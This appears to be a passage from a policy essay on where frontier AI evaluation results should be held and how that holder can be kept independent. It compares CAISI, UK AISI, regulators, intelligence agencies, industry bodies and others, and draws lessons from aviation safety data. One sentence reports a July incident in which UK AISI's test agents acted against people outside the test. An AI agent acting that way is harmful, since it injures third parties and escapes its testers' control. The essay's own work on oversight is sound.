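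Transformer adds that the developers' reports on these models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, but developers choose what to include, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Informal reporting could mean anything from a weekly call to a requirement to clear every finding. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of a changed result.

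The public evidence is therefore strong for the turnover of directors, weaker for the extent of the publication halt, and weakest for the new reporting line, and none of it shows that anyone changed an evaluation score.

CAISI's mission also creates a conflict of interest. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, which included supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad but not independent testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is also industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. An organisation that promotes American models has a reason to prefer results that make them look good, whoever its staff report to.

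OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to get more money and responsibility. OpenAI may value CAISI's expertise, but it might also prefer a voluntary civilian tester to security officials who could delay its products.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

The Associated Press reports that some people think a direct line to the White House would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The decisions on Mythos and Fable support this view. If influence depended on access to the president, a small office inside NIST was badly placed, and a direct line might have brought its test results into the discussion.

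Britain's institute is close to the government's leaders but, as far as is publicly known, doesn't need anyone's approval for its scores. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI.

Being able to brief the president's staff would make CAISI more useful, but needing their approval before recording or reporting a result would make its records less reliable. One safeguard is to store a dated copy of each result before anyone outside the testing team sees it. Officials could still dispute the finding, but an auditor could see whether it changed after they were briefed.

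The White House may not be the best place for a permanent store of results either. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, so a later president could abolish it without asking Congress. The Associated Press does not say whether CAISI's staff report to the force.

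### Britain's institute and the two budgets

UK AISI is also part of a government department and has no regulatory powers. Civil service rules make it harder for a minister to dismiss its staff at will, but no AI law protects its remit, budget or right to publish.

Leaders of the institute have had ties to organisations it needs to be independent of. Adam Beaumont, its interim director before Henry de Zoete, had been a senior AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The Indian Express. The sale removed a direct financial conflict. Hiring from GCHQ is harder to judge, because the institute needs that expertise and GCHQ does not necessarily have any control over its former employees.

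The better evidence of UK AISI's independence is that it has publicly disclosed its own problems, though doing so embarrassed the institute or the government. It published a detailed report on the July incident in which its test agents acted against people outside the test, and de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1.

Funding also affects independence, because an institute that can't pay for experts has to rely more on developers' help. Press comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's budgets differ mostly because they count different things. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, but it counts $15 million for CAISI this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million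 loan spread over two years. That implies just under $90 million for UK AISI, so both comparisons fit a budget of $80–90 million.

The Indian Express reports that UK AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing. This must be a total over several years, since an annual budget of that size would be 48 times CAISI's appropriation. UK AISI has about 100 employees, more than three times as many as CAISI according to Transformer, so CAISI probably has around 30.

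A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that procedural rules allow. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed other departments, because Commerce's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. One option is the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and supercomputers. Another is the defence department, but moving CAISI there would create a military conflict of interest in place of the commercial one.

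### Other possible holders

Any holder needs access to models, the expertise to test them and the security to protect the results. It also needs developers to be candid with it, and someone outside has to be able to hold it to account. The table gives a rough judgment of six candidates:

| Holder | Access | Expertise | Security | Developers' candour | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Good while developers consent | Strong, but CAISI is small | Good, with lapses | High | Weak without a law |
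| Regulator | Can compel | Has to build it | Good | Low | Courts and legislature |
| Intelligence agency | Good | Strongest on cyber | Best | Uncertain | Mostly behind closed doors |
| Industry body | Members' models | Strong | Varies | High on shared threats, low on scores | To its members |
| Non-profit evaluator | By invitation | Strong | Limited | High | To funders and readers |
| International agency | Needs governments' consent | Would have to borrow it | Depends on its members | Low at first | To member governments |

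Regulators have an encouraging precedent in car safety. The Associated Press points out that the US road safety agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards. But the agency can buy its cars from dealers. An AI regulator could get open-weight models without the developer's help, but to test an unreleased closed model it would need that help or a legal power to demand access. The developer would also know that a bad result could lead to a penalty.

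An intelligence agency would protect the results best and knows most about cyber attacks. In June, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". This division is sensible because agencies whose work is secret are unlikely to publish much, and they may focus less on biology or loss of control over AI than on cyber security. As Budd notes, the June executive order already lets the NSA's director decide when it is appropriate to share assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers.

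The obvious industry body to hold the results is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that companies use it to build a norm of publishing more about the automation of AI research. That makes it a reasonable channel for information its members want to share, but it would be a poor judge of them, because they fund it and could leave. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten members of Congress from both parties made a similar objection after the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting". Competition law would also make it risky for rivals to run a shared store of unreleased scores.

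A non-profit evaluator such as METR is more independent of ministers and can publish without their approval. But the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop working with those evaluators. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify their work. This would produce a separate set of findings for each company. Someone would still have to combine them, and the government could do so only if its power to verify included a right to the underlying results.

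*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, which would first run evaluations, then agree on safeguards and later monitor compliance. Governments would have a reason to join, since only compliant countries could import the most advanced chips. Such a holder would depend less on any one government. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and in 2026 the White House asked companies to keep new models even from Britain until American agencies had tested them. The agency would also have to promote AI research while policing it, a combination that already causes problems at CAISI.

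A civilian institute is the best of the six possible holders for now because it already has access and expertise, and developers have less to fear from it than from a regulator. Its weakness is accountability, which a law could improve. It would be much harder to give an industry body an interest in exposing its members, or to make an intelligence agency open.

### What aviation's shared safety data can teach

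Competing American airlines pool their safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry set up in 2007. More than 40 airlines contribute flight-recorder data and crew reports. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the government, holds the data and removes identifying details before analysis. An airline can compare itself with the industry but can't see a named competitor's record.

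NASA's older scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), collects confidential reports from pilots and others. In both programmes, the organisation that holds the data is separate from the FAA, which can punish airlines and pilots. An AI registry could copy this separation by keeping the testing institute apart from any regulator.

The anonymity would be harder to copy. Suppose 40 airlines of equal size average 3 risky landings per 1,000. An airline with a rate of 5 can work out that the other 39 average 2.95, so it learns that it is doing badly but nothing about any particular rival. With only five developers, the same calculation can come close to exposing a single rival's score, so removing the names gives little protection.

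Aviation also has far more events to learn from. If a particular failure never occurs in 10 million flights, its true rate is very probably below 3 in 10 million. If an institute evaluates 40 different models and none shows a particular dangerous ability, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%, and even that assumes the next model will resemble the last 40. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so last year's near-misses help predict next year's risks. An AI developer may release a model with an ability that no earlier model had, so the registry needs tests for events that have not yet happened as well as records of past ones.

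Airlines also have more reason to cooperate than AI developers do. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, whereas an AI developer may win customers when a rival's model fails. Most results in an AI registry would come from companies, but the ASRS approach would suit reports from individuals. For example, an engineer who believes that a colleague barely tried to elicit a dangerous ability could report it confidentially to a body that can't punish anyone.

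Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that, before the crash, the government had records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other there, including 85 when they were very close. An institute could also hold a complete record of a spreading capability and still fail to warn anyone, so it needs a rule for who must respond to an alarm and how soon.

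### Checks on the holder

The first check is a duty to publish on fixed dates. British official statisticians announce release dates in advance and decide for themselves when figures are ready, which makes it harder for ministers to hide bad news. An AI safety institute could publish a report every six months with the number of models it had tested, the number of results it had withheld and the reasons. For example, it might report withholding six results, five because the models were unreleased and one for national security. Readers would learn nothing about the scores but could see if the withheld share suddenly rose. The law should require publication unless the director gives written reasons to a legislative committee, since the wording "as appropriate" did not protect CAISI.

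An outside auditor could check a random sample of the records. If someone had altered 5% of the records, a sample of 60 would include at least one altered record 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). To recognise the alteration, the auditor would need clearance and access to the original logs. A sample can't include deleted records, so the auditor should also ask developers which of their models the institute tested and compare their lists with the registry.

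Protecting the director's job is harder in the United States, where the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing agency heads. Congress could instead require notice and reasons, as it does for the inspectors general who investigate federal departments, whom the president can remove only after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice, and a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. A notice rule might have made Burns's removal slower and more public but probably could not have prevented it.

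Legislators can also demand answers. Between June and October 2026, members of Congress from both parties sent at least four letters about CAISI or the government's model testing. Budd asked for CAISI's research to be public. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators asked how the government restricts models and argued that the process needed a basis in law. Khanna asked about CAISI's leadership, and two other Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the secret testing framework, according to Gold's (2026) *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

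The administration could ignore these letters, and even a lawsuit had limited success. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents on the framework despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January 2027 their committee chairs should be able to issue subpoenas, but a committee that first learns of a problem from the press will be acting late. The law could require regular reports to designated committees, with an unclassified version and a classified annex, the format the five senators requested. It could also let the institute's director go directly to those committees if an official tried to change a result.
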